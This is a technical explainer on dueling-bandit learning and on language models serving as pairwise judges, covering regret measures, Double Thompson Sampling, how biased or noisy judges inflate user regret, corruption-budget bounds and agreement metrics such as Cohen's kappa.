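# Language models as pairwise judges in dueling-bandit and preference-elicitation loops

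## How learning from comparisons works, and where a language model enters

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a program repeatedly offers two options and learns only which one somebody prefers. The name comes from the older multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with its own arm, and has to discover which machine pays best from the amount each pull returns. Dueling bandits don't need a number like this, so they suit things that people can compare but not measure, such as the taste of two dishes or the usefulness of two summaries. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reason for learning from comparisons, which is that a person's choice between two options is often more reliable than a score, which can be arbitrary.

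For years people supplied the verdicts, often without noticing, since clicking on one search result rather than another counts as a preference. Developers now often ask a large language model instead, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can read two answers and name the better one. The mathematics of the loop stays the same, but how useful its guarantees are depends on what kinds of errors the model makes.

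### Arms, duels and the preference matrix

The options being compared are called arms, and they can be restaurants, search algorithms, prompts, answers to a question or whole AI models. In each round the learner, an algorithm, picks two arms for a duel and receives one bit recording which won. The verdicts are noisy (the same person may choose differently tomorrow), so the theory gives each pair a probability that the first arm wins. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) collects these probabilities in a table called the preference matrix. An arm "beats" another if it wins their duel with probability above one half, and the gap between them is the distance of that probability from one half.

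Suppose a company is choosing among three prompts for a chatbot. Each row below gives the chance that a user prefers the prompt on the left.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The learner sees only wins and losses, not this table, and estimates each entry by the share of duels won so far. The number of duels it needs depends mostly on the gaps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, a 95 per cent margin of error shrinks to 0.3 after about 20 duels, to 0.1 after about 185, and to 0.01 after about 18,400. So the learner can tell A from C almost at once, but trying to separate two nearly equal prompts can use up all the available duels.

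### Which arm counts as the best

Prompt A beats both of its rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If C instead beat A with probability 0.6, the preferences would form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Zoghi and colleagues point out that comparisons of search algorithms regularly produce matrices without a Condorcet winner, and that in some realistic cases the chance of having one drops quickly as the number of arms grows. An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner may then keep comparing arms and never reach a decision.

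They aim instead for the Copeland winner, the arm that beats the most other arms. At least one always exists, because some count has to be the largest. In the table, A beats two other prompts, B beats one and C beats none. In the circular version, each prompt beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners, and a company that wants to deploy one prompt can't use this criterion to choose between them.

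Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, object that a Copeland winner can lose to an arm that is not a Copeland winner, and that adding duplicate arms can change the result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding an exact copy of B makes A the sole winner, because A now beats two arms while every other arm still beats one, even though no preference has changed. This could matter for a pool of machine-written prompts, many of which paraphrase each other. Dudík and colleagues prefer the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the arms that on average beats or ties with every single arm.

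Many papers avoid the difficulty by assuming more. Under the Bradley-Terry model each arm i has a hidden score s(i), and the difference of two scores fixes the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

In the example, A's win rate of 0.6 over B means a score difference of about 0.41, and B's win rate of 0.7 over C means a difference of about 0.85. These add up to about 1.25, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.78, close to the 0.8 in the table. With 100 arms, 99 differences are enough to determine the win rates for all 4,950 pairs. The assumption also rules out circular preferences, so if the real preferences are circular, a learner that fits scores to them will still produce a consistent ranking.

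### Regret, and when it does not matter

While the learner is finding out which prompt is best, it keeps using worse ones. Regret is the total loss from using them. An arm's gap is the margin by which the best arm beats it, here 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe three ways to combine the gaps of the two arms in a duel into one regret value per round: the average, the larger (strong regret) or the smaller (weak regret). The regret values for four rounds of the example are as follows.

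| Round | Duel | Average | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B against C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A against C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | A against B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | A against A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The duel of A with itself in round 4 teaches the learner nothing, but it is how the theory represents a learner that has stopped asking and simply uses A. Papers define regret differently, so their totals are rarely comparable. Some authors define strong regret as the sum of the two gaps, which would give 0.80 here. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, add 1 for each round that falls short, regardless of the size of the gaps, which gives a strong regret of 3 and a weak regret of 1.

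Whether weak or strong regret fits depends on how the options are used. Chen and Frazier give the example of a food-delivery app that shows two restaurants. The customer is content as long as her favourite is one of them, so weak regret fits. A search engine that mixes the results of two ranking algorithms on one page serves its user best when both halves come from the better algorithm, so strong regret fits.

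The choice between weak and strong regret changes what a learner can achieve. The Winner Stays algorithm keeps the arm with the best record in the duel and tests challengers against it. Once the best arm holds that place, further tests add no weak regret, and the expected total provably stays below a fixed bound however long the algorithm runs. Under strong regret, every test of a challenger adds to the total, which must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

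In best-arm identification, the learner runs duels until it is confident enough to name one arm, then stops. It is penalized only for the number of duels, not for which arms it compares along the way. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connects regret minimization and best-arm identification to two situations in AI development. A company that improves a chatbot on live traffic needs to keep regret low, because users read every answer. A company that pays annotators wants as few labels as possible, and bad answers do no harm as long as they are informative. An offline search that uses a language-model judge looks more like the annotator case, with the number of model calls as the quantity to minimize.

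### Learning one person's tastes

Preference elicitation aims to produce a usable estimate of one person's preferences across many options, not just a winner. People tire of questions quickly, so the learner can't run 185 duels for each pair, and each answer has to provide information about options that were not in the duel. Describing each arm by features makes this possible. If restaurants differ in price, distance and cuisine, a choice between two of them carries information about hundreds of others. Chen and Frazier cite a method by Jamieson and Nowak that sorts N arms with d features in about d log N steps, compared with about N log N without features.

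The learner also has to choose its questions well. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), by Verma, Lin and colleagues, a neural network estimates how much the labeller values each option. The learner first looks for the situation (a user's request, say) in which some pair of options differs most from anything it has asked about. One arm is the option with the highest estimate for that situation, and the other is an option that either scores well or is still uncertain by comparison. Verma, Lin and colleagues judge the learner only by its final recommendations, using their worst shortfall over all situations rather than regret. They prove under the Bradley-Terry model that this shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. The labeller may be a person or a simulator, so the method does not depend on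 who answers.

### Judge, learner or arm

In papers that combine language models with dueling bandits, the model can play three different roles. It can be the judge, which reads two options and picks the better one. It can also be the learner, which decides which two arms to compare next, or an arm, when the duel compares models or the answers they write.

In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, the language model supplies the arms, which are its candidate answers to a prompt. The system picks two of these answers, an annotator chooses between them, and the system uses the choice to train the model. This is the usual way of fitting a language model to human preferences, and Liu and colleagues restate it as a dueling bandit to ask which pairs of answers are worth labeling. One model can have several roles in the loop at once, for instance when it judges a duel in which one of the answers is its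 own.

### A language model as learner

In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used language models as the learner and compared them with nine standard algorithms. GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest language model overall. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results should not be used to predict how current systems would perform.

The five arms were numbered options with no content, and a simulator drew each verdict from a preference matrix that the experimenters had written. In each round the model read a description of the problem, a summary of all wins and losses so far and an instruction to think step by step, and then chose the next pair to compare. The best arm beat the runner-up about 71 per cent of the time in the easier of the two main tests and about 56 per cent in the harder one. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds. Each model had five runs, a small sample, while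 each algorithm had twenty.

GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than all nine algorithms in these two tests. It found the best arm quickly and kept it in nearly every duel. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 Turbo had higher strong regret than the good algorithms because it kept comparing the same top arms and rarely committed to one. The same behaviour explains both results, since a learner that always includes the best arm but never stops testing it against others has no weak regret and accumulates strong regret steadily.

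Part of the trouble was that the models misunderstood the task. When asked directly, they answered that an arm cannot duel itself, even though the prompt stated that the maximum reward comes from such a duel. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, committed more often and had lower strong regret than GPT-4 Turbo, but it sometimes picked two poor arms. In one transcript, it correctly identified arm 5 as the best, then looked for the arms with the highest win rates against arm 5 and chose arms 3 and 2.

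GPT-4 Turbo also got stuck choosing among the weaker arms when the experimenters inserted a false history in which each of those arms had beaten the best one ten times. With ten arms, or with circular preferences among the losing arms, it still did well early on but then fell behind.

Xia and colleagues therefore built LEAD, which combines the language model with an older algorithm, Interleaved Filter 2, that eliminates arms until one remains. The model proposes two arms. The program plays them against each other, up to a set number of duels, then plays the winner against every remaining arm. If the model's candidate loses, the program runs a round of Interleaved Filter 2 before asking the model again.

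With K arms, T rounds and a gap ε between the best arm and the runner-up, expected strong regret provably grows no faster than K log T / ε, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the model proposes. If the model's proposals always contain the best arm from some round onwards, expected weak regret is at most about the number of rounds before that point plus K log K / ε, however long the run lasts. Both results assume that the arms have a consistent order and that the gaps behave regularly, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. The program can't simply trust the model, because a further theorem shows that a learner that follows good advice closely enough to incur no regret beyond the model's own early mistakes will incur a constant amount of regret per round for ever if the model is always wrong.

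In the experiments, LEAD still found the best arm within 2,000 rounds when the prompt told the model to minimise its reward. Its advantage over the standard algorithms on strong regret depended on the confidence setting. LEAD did better at the loosest setting the team tried, which they had tuned for performance, but slightly worse than its competitors at the strictest of the three tuned settings.

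*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a classical procedure to choose the duel, and the model only predicts, from past verdicts, how likely one arm is to beat another. The first arm is the one with the highest average predicted chance of beating randomly drawn opponents, and the second is the one with the best predicted chance of beating the first. In related tests with numerical rewards, letting the model choose arms directly worked about as well when the arms had meaningful descriptions, and much worse when they had none. Both papers seem to support keeping the bookkeeping and exploration in ordinary code. In most systems that use a model as judge, the learner is an ordinary algorithm.

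### One round of Double Thompson Sampling

One of the nine algorithms in that comparison was Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu designed for dueling bandits (*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, 2016). In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner draws a random guess from its current beliefs, acts as if the guess were true, and updates its beliefs with the result. It still tries uncertain options because a random guess sometimes favours them. The dueling version samples twice per round, once to choose each arm.

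After 100 duels among the same three prompts, A has won 24 of 40 against B and 24 of 30 against C, and B has won 21 of 30 against C.

The learner first removes arms that have little chance of being the Copeland winner. It adds a margin of √(α log t / n) to each observed win rate, where n is the number of duels between that pair and t is the current round. It then counts how many rivals each arm could still beat at these raised rates. With α = 0.51, a common setting, C's rate against A rises from 0.20 to 0.48. That is still below one half, so C could beat at most one rival, while A and B could each still beat two. The learner therefore keeps A and B as candidates for the first arm.

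The learner then makes its first random draw, sampling a win probability for each pair from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that is centred near the observed win rate and narrows as duels accumulate. Its two parameters are the wins plus one and the losses plus one, so 25 and 17 for A against B. Suppose the draws are 0.55 for A over B, 0.78 for A over C and 0.66 for B over C. A beats two arms in these draws and B beats one, so A becomes the first arm. About one time in ten, the draw for A over B would fall below one half, and B would usually become the first arm instead.

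To choose the second arm, the learner makes new draws of each arm's chance of beating A, with A's chance against itself fixed at 0.5. It excludes any arm that almost certainly beats A, since that duel would add little information, and picks the arm with the highest draw among the rest. B's draws centre on 0.4, so usually no draw exceeds 0.5 and A duels itself, which doesn't require calling the judge. In about one round in ten, B's draw exceeds 0.5 and B duels A. The chance of this happening for C is below one in a thousand.

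The judge then reads the outputs of A and B and picks a winner. If it picks A, the record becomes 25 wins for A in 41 comparisons, the curve narrows slightly, and the learner waits a little longer before trying B again. The learner moves from exploring to committing without anyone having to set when it switches.

The removal step at the start is easy to underrate. Wu and Liu describe a case in which the Condorcet winner beats every rival with probability 0.501, while a second arm beats all the others with certainty. With random draws alone, the second arm would look like the winner for a very long time. With the removal step, the algorithm eventually rules it out because it repeatedly loses to the true winner by a narrow margin. Wu and Liu prove that regret, measured in Copeland scores, grows at most with K² log T, and more slowly in K when a Condorcet winner exists. Liu and colleagues caution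 that the method targets regret and may be a poor match when only the final answer counts.

All of this assumes that the matrix does not change over time, that verdicts are independent from one round to the next, and that the order of the two options does not matter. Wu and Liu state the last assumption explicitly for human users. A language model's verdicts can depend on the order, and a hundred answers from it to the same question may give no more information than one.

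The setup also assumes that the preference matrix behind the verdicts is the one that matters, which is natural when the judges are human users. A language-model judge has its own matrix, separate from the users', and the learner sees only verdicts from the judge's. Suppose the judge prefers B to A with probability 0.55 and otherwise agrees with the users. Double Thompson Sampling would then settle on B, the correct choice under the judge's matrix, and the users would lose 0.1 in every round after that.

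## What a judge's errors cost in regret

Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that uses only prompt B has a regret of 1,000 under the users' matrix and zero under the judge's. Both figures are correct sums of gaps, but the company cares about the one from the users' matrix.

### Two ways of counting regret

A regret bound for a dueling-bandit algorithm measures regret by the preference matrix that produces the verdicts. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022), for example, describes an algorithm whose expected regret over T rounds with K arms is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preference matrices. With three prompts as the arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 694. Because the theorem assumes nothing about the matrices, it also covers a language-model judge, however poor its judgments. But it limits only the regret measured by the judge's matrix, not what the users lose.

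Papers on biased judges therefore measure the loss against a trusted standard. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, write q for the judge's probability of preferring the first option, p* for the human population's, and δ = q − p* for the judge's error on that pair. In the example, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.45 and the users do with probability 0.60, so δ is −0.15. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) studies a learner that can query either a cheap, weak judge or an expensive verifier, and computes regret only from the verifier's averages.

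The error δ also accounts for the difference between the two regret counts. Measured against A, a round spent on B adds regret of 0.10 under the users' matrix and −0.05, a small gain, under the judge's. The difference of 0.15 is the size of the judge's error on that pair. Whichever arm is the standard, human regret equals regret under the judge's matrix plus the amount by which the judge underrates that arm against the arms the learner used. A guarantee for the judge's matrix is useful to people only if that extra amount stays small.

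### Symmetric error: the same winner after more duels

Suppose first that the judge shares the users' preferences but is careless, and reverses every verdict with the same probability e. An arm that should win with probability P now wins if it deserved to and the verdict stands, or if it deserved to lose and the judge reversed the verdict. The chance is

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = P + (1 − 2P)e

If the judge reverses each preference with probability e, it multiplies every gap P − ½ by 1 − 2e, where P is the win rate without errors. With e = 0.2, A's win rate over B falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and the gap from 0.10 to 0.06.

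As long as e is below one half, no entry of the matrix crosses one half, so the Condorcet winner and the Copeland counts don't change. The von Neumann lottery doesn't change either, because multiplying every entry's gap from one half by the same positive number doesn't affect which lotteries beat which. At e = 0.5 every verdict is a coin toss, and above 0.5 every pairwise preference is reversed.

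The number of duels the learner needs to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so symmetric error multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2e)². The table applies this to the duel between A and B, with the 95 per cent margin of error set equal to the gap.

| Flip rate e | A's observed win rate | Gap | Duels needed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 185 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 290 | 1.6 |
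| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 510 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1,150 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4,600 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 18,400 | 100 |

Model calls are cheap, so a developer can often accept the values in the upper half of this table. Near the bottom, even a learner with many rounds doesn't have enough.

The two ways of counting regret also differ here, but only by a constant factor. For algorithms whose regret grows with log T divided by the gap, the judge's errors make the learner run 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many duels. Users lose the full gap in each of those duels, so human regret rises by the same factor. By the judge's matrix, each duel adds only 1 − 2e times as much regret, so the total rises by 1/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.2, human regret rises by a factor of 2.8 and regret by the judge's matrix rises by a factor of 1.7. A developer who computes regret from the judge's verdicts would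 underestimate the users' loss by 40 per cent.

Anyone who knows e can undo the shrinkage by dividing each observed gap by 1 − 2e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory of training language models on noisy preferences, but in practice it chooses the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. The correction matters when the goal is to estimate the probabilities themselves. *ROPO* (2024) proves that direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a language model on preference pairs, learns the shrunken probabilities, which are off by 2e times the distance of P from one half. At e = 0.2, a preference of 0.80 becomes 0.68, while an even preference is unchanged. A company that only wants the best prompt can ignore this, but a learner eliciting one person's tastes would underestimate how strong her preferences are.

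### Systematic error: a loss in every round

Suppose the judge's errors are biased so that its winner is a different arm from the human winner, and people prefer their own winner to the judge's with probability 1/2 + Δ. If the learner uses only the judge's winner in all but N of the T rounds, human regret is at least Δ(T − N). Good algorithms keep N small, often on the order of log T, so human regret grows approximately as ΔT.

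A very simple learner shows the difference in scale. It duels A against B until the margin of error is as small as the observed gap, then uses the winner for the rest of 10,000 rounds. (The figures assume that it reads the judge's preference correctly.)

| Judge | Duels before committing | Arm chosen | Users' regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 185 | A | 9 |
| Reverses 20% of verdicts at random | 512 | A | 26 |
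| Prefers B with probability 0.55 | 738 | B | 963 |

Changing 15 per cent of the verdicts on A and B from wins for A to wins for B is enough to produce the judge in the last row. This judge can agree with users about every other pair. It is better than the careless judge by the usual measure, the share of verdicts that are right, but it causes users 37 times as much regret.

A better algorithm increases the regret because it commits to B sooner. A slower learner that needed 5,000 duels before committing to B would leave users with a regret of 750, since half of the prompts it used in those duels were A. Choosing between A and B by coin toss throughout would result in a regret of 500.

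No algorithm can avoid this problem using the verdicts alone. Suppose two companies use the same judge. The first company's users agree with the judge, so using A adds 0.05 regret per round. The second has the users from the example, so using B adds 0.10 per round. The verdicts have the same distribution in both companies, so a learner will use A equally often, on average, in each. The larger of the two companies' regrets is smallest when the learner uses A two-thirds of the time, which gives each company a regret of about 333 over 10,000 rounds. To do better, the learner needs information that the verdicts don't contain, such as a sample of human judgments.

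A biased judge doesn't always choose the wrong arm. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) studies evaluations that are shifted by a fixed amount for one group of actions. It finds that an uncorrected algorithm has linear regret when the shift goes against the group containing the best action and the action with the best evaluations is in the other group. If the judge's bias favours the arm that people like best, the gap widens and the learner needs fewer duels. If A won 75 per cent of duels against B instead of 60, about 30 duels would be enough.

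*Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* (Tang, Zhou and Huang, 2025) starts with the case in which the learner knows its evaluators' bias. They note that even then, the bias is hard to separate from the feedback. A win for B looks the same whether B was better or the evaluator favored it.

Best-arm identification has no running loss that people could use to notice the judge's errors. The learner stops after its 738 duels and selects B with high confidence, and users' losses begin when the company deploys it.

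Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or fixed. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time may err at random on every pair, or it may always be right on four pairs out of five and always wrong on the fifth. Asking the second judge about the same pair again doesn't help. If its fixed mistakes fall on pairs independently of each other, the true best of three arms beats both rivals with probability 0.64, but the best of ten beats all nine with probability of about 0.13. When the arms are prompts, each duel can use a fresh input, and mistakes that are fixed for each input average out over many inputs as long as they don't favour one prompt. When the arms are individual answers, every duel between the same two answers shows the judge the same texts, so repeating the duel doesn't average out its fixed mistakes.

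### A budget of false verdicts

Theorists have also studied mistakes without assuming any pattern in them. In their model, verdicts come from the true preference matrix, and an adversary then falsifies some of them. The only limit is on the total amount of falsification, called the corruption budget and written C (unrelated to prompt C). Regret is measured against the true matrix, so these results, unlike ordinary guarantees, concern the regret that people care about. The model was designed for malicious users and fraudulent clicks, but a proof that holds for every pattern of falsification also covers a judge's unintentional mistakes.

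For a fixed set of K arms with a Condorcet winner, Saha and Gaillard bound expected regret by

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δₖ + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C

where Δₖ is the gap of arm k, the sum runs over all arms except the best, and Δ_min is the smallest gap. For the three prompts and 10,000 rounds the bound is about 709 without corruption. A hundred false verdicts raise it to 909.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of counting regret. False verdicts can mislead the learner into worse choices, which adds at most C to the regret measured by the falsified verdicts. Converting that to true regret adds at most another C. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) uses a similar conversion for ordinary bandits, where the two regrets differ by a term of order C. Readers who overlook this difference can misread a published bound. For example, Saha and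 Gaillard point to a bound by Zimmert and Seldin for ordinary bandits that looks much better than their own because it grows only with the square root of C, but it applies to regret measured by the falsified feedback.

Their algorithm runs two ordinary bandit learners, one for each side of the duel. Each draws its arm at random from a distribution it keeps updating, and takes a loss when its arm is beaten. The regret of the duels equals the average of the two learners' regrets, so robustness already proven for ordinary bandits carries over. Every arm keeps some chance of being drawn, so an early run of false verdicts can't permanently remove the best arm, as it could in a method that eliminates arms.

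This was a large improvement on *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021), whose algorithm also works without knowing C but has a corruption term of order K²C/Δ_min. In the three-prompt example, the factor K²/Δ_min is 90, compared with 2 for Saha and Gaillard. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) gives a bound of order K² log T + C√(log T), which also avoids dividing C by the smallest gap.

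These budgets do not all count the same thing. Saha and Gaillard add up the falsified results of every duel the best arm could have had in each round, including duels that never took place. A judge with a fixed matrix fits this model because we can imagine it judging every pair in every round. But if it underrates the best arm against many rivals, it uses up the budget many times faster than we would expect from its error rate.

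### Contextual duels and the price of not knowing C

In contextual duels the situation changes from round to round, as when every user sends a different request, and d features describe each option. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let the adversary see the chosen pair and the true verdict before it decides whether to flip. C is the number of flipped verdicts. Their algorithm has regret of order

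(d√T + dC)/κ

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case, provided that T is at least dC and at least 4d²/25. The first term is the price of learning from honest but noisy verdicts and the second is the price of corruption. The two are equal when C = √T, which is 100 false verdicts in 10,000 rounds, or one per cent. If the judge makes more mistakes than that, its errors dominate the bound.

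The algorithm fits scores to the verdicts but gives less weight to a verdict on a pair that differs strongly from earlier pairs, because the estimate for such a pair rests on little evidence and one false verdict could move it a long way. The cap on the weights is inversely proportional to C, the number of false verdicts, which limits how far they can shift the estimate in total.

The bound assumes that a known set of features describes the options and that the true reward is linear in them. κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a win probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between −B and B, 1/κ is at least about 9.5 for B = 1 and about 405 for B = 3. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, 1/κ grows so fast with B because when one option wins almost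 every time, another win adds little information about how much better it is. Di and colleagues have a second algorithm, for the Bradley-Terry curve, that removes κ from the √T term. κ remains in the corruption term because an adversary can flip comparisons where the curve is flat.

The learner also has to know C to set the weights, but a developer doesn't know in advance how many mistakes a judge will make. Di and colleagues let the developer choose a tolerance instead. If the true number of false verdicts stays below it, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If the number goes above it, they can guarantee only that regret grows no faster than T, which is true of any learner. A tolerance of √T keeps the order of growth at d√T. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and others that an algorithm cannot be near-optimal on honest feedback and also keep regret sublinear at higher levels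 of corruption.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) also allows verdicts to arrive late, which could happen when people supply some of them. The delays add a separate term to the regret bound instead of multiplying the corruption term, which remains of order dC. The method still uses the size of C for tuning. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reports upper and lower bounds that also contain dC for ordinary linear bandits, where the learner sees a noisy reward instead of a comparison, so the dC term does not come from the use of duels.

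### Errors that fade

People often get better at judging as they learn what they like. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask whether this makes their feedback easier to learn from. In their model, the error shifts the difference in value between the two options before the person chooses, and in round t the shift is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1). The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the error fades faster when ρ is smaller. Over T rounds, the shifts total at most order T^ρ.

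Cheng and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is at least of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ, and give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring d and constants, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 100 for ρ = 0.5, 1,000 for ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 for ρ = 1. The first value is no higher than it would be without these errors. Arbitrary corruption with the same total gives the same orders of regret, which surprised Cheng and colleagues because errors in their model can only shift the odds of a verdict, whereas arbitrary corruption can reverse it. They say the result suggests but does not prove that fading errors are as harmful as arbitrary ones, because the two settings differ. Their options vary continuously and their value function is strongly concave (it curves down from a single peak), whereas Di and colleagues use linear rewards.

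A language model's errors probably do not fade at all. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt does not improve as it answers more queries, which corresponds to ρ = 1. Developers can improve the judge by revising its instructions or calibrating it. *Beyond Static Bias* models a weak judge that improves with the number of queries but keeps some bias for each arm, because it need not converge to the evaluator it stands in for. The total error from a constant bias, however small, grows in proportion to T.

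### When the judge errs on a fixed share of rounds

A judge that gets five per cent of its verdicts wrong keeps making errors at that rate throughout the run, so C is 0.05 T and every bound above contains a term that grows linearly with T.

The tilted judge from the earlier example reverses 15 per cent of the verdicts on A and B, so C, the number of reversed verdicts, is 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. Saha and Gaillard's bound on regret is then about 3,700. The largest possible regret with these three prompts is 3,000, from using prompt C in every round. The bound still holds, but even a learner that ignored every verdict would satisfy it. In the contextual case, the limit comes at a lower error rate. Di and colleagues' lower bound reaches the order of T once the share of false verdicts is about 1/d, where d is the number of features. That share is 10 per cent for ten features and 1 per cent for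 a hundred.

Work on contaminated bandits finds the same limit. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) let each observation come from an arbitrary source with a fixed probability. They show that the true distributions are then only partly identifiable, even with infinite data. Suppose that a fifth of the verdicts in duels between prompts A and B can be anything at all, and that A wins 45 per cent of all verdicts. A's true win rate could then lie anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.56, and more duels will not settle which prompt is better. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that the best arm can still be identified despite this uncertainty, but a developer with two nearly equal prompts can't assume that.

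A judge with a ten per cent error rate can still be useful, because the lower bounds describe the most harmful arrangement of a given number of mistakes. False verdicts in just over 10 per cent of their duels can make B look better than A if all of them go against A, but it takes more than 50 per cent if they fall at random. Saha and Gaillard tested their algorithm and four others, including Double Thompson Sampling, on simulated problems with ten arms in which they flipped the winner at random in 20 or 40 per cent of rounds. Regret rose considerably for all five, but their algorithm still tended to converge, and sooner than the others. The budget theory gives no useful guarantee at those error rates, but by the calculation for symmetric error, the winner stays the same and the number of duels is multiplied by 2.8 at 20 per cent and by 25 at 40 per cent.

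Developers therefore need to know how strongly a language-model judge's errors favour particular arms, which is more informative than the error rate. The corruption budget does not measure this bias.

### Mistakes on near-ties

Defenders of model judges can reply that most of the mistakes may do little harm. A judge is most likely to disagree with people when two answers are almost equally good, and a user who gets the slightly worse one loses almost nothing. The corruption budget doesn't reflect this, because a false verdict on a near-tie uses up as much of it as a false verdict on an obvious case.

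Suppose the judge's probability is within η of the human probability for every pair. If an arm wins under the judge, the human favourite beats it with probability at most 1/2 + η, so a learner that settles on that arm has human regret of at most η per round. Total regret still grows linearly in T, but slowly when η is small. For η = 0.01, it is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds. Even a flawless judge would hardly have prevented that loss, since detecting a gap of 0.01 takes more duels than the run has rounds. In a run of T rounds, mistakes about gaps smaller than roughly 1/√T add at most √T regret, which the learner would incur anyway.

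The reply works if the judge's errors are small compared with the gaps between good and bad arms. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Double Thompson Sampling to search 20 prompts for the most accurate one. With an oracle that always preferred the more accurate prompt, the algorithm found the best one by round 4. With a language-model judge, the leading prompt ended up at about rank 2 on one task and 2.5 on another, which fits the idea that mistakes near the top are harmless. On a third task, the leading prompt stayed around ranks 6 to 8, so the search missed five or more better prompts out of 20. That is a lot, although ranks don't measure how much accuracy was lost.

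A test on randomly chosen pairs may not reveal which kind of task a developer has, because the learner does not choose its pairs at random. Du and colleagues show that a judge can be well calibrated on a reference set, because its errors cancel out, and still mislead a learner that selects its own comparisons. Suppose the judge overrates the first option by 0.1 on half of the reference pairs and underrates it by 0.1 on the other half, so its average error is zero. If the first half is more informative for the learner, and it draws 90 per cent of its duels from there, the average error in the verdicts it learns from is 0.08, almost as large as the gap between A and B.

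## How far a model's choices match human choices

Developers usually test a judge by collecting human verdicts on a sample of pairs and measuring how often the judge picks the same winner, which is called the agreement rate. Papers that use a model in place of people often quote this rate, but it also depends on how they treat chance agreement and ties, and on how much people disagree among themselves.

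### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who toss coins agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, or κ, measures how far a judge gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each chose each verdict as often as they do now but ignored the pair being judged. κ is 0 for a judge that agrees with the human rater no more often than this, and 1 for a judge that always agrees.

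Suppose a company compares a new chatbot's answers with an old one's, and people prefer the new chatbot in 80 per cent of pairs. A judge that always picks the new chatbot, without reading the answers, agrees with people 80 per cent of the time. If the labels are "new" and "old", chance agreement is also 80 per cent and κ is 0. If the company instead shuffles the order within each pair and records only "first" or "second", chance agreement is 50 per cent and the same judge's κ is 0.60. κ therefore corrects for a judge's habit only when that habit shows up in the labels.

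In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models compared answers from the viewpoint of different kinds of users. The models agreed with each other on 78 per cent of verdicts. Fleiss's κ, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, was 0.39, which implies chance agreement of about 64 per cent. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90 per cent agreement between a model and people, with a κ of 0.80, which implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent. The second κ is about twice the first, although the agreement rates differ by 12 percentage points.

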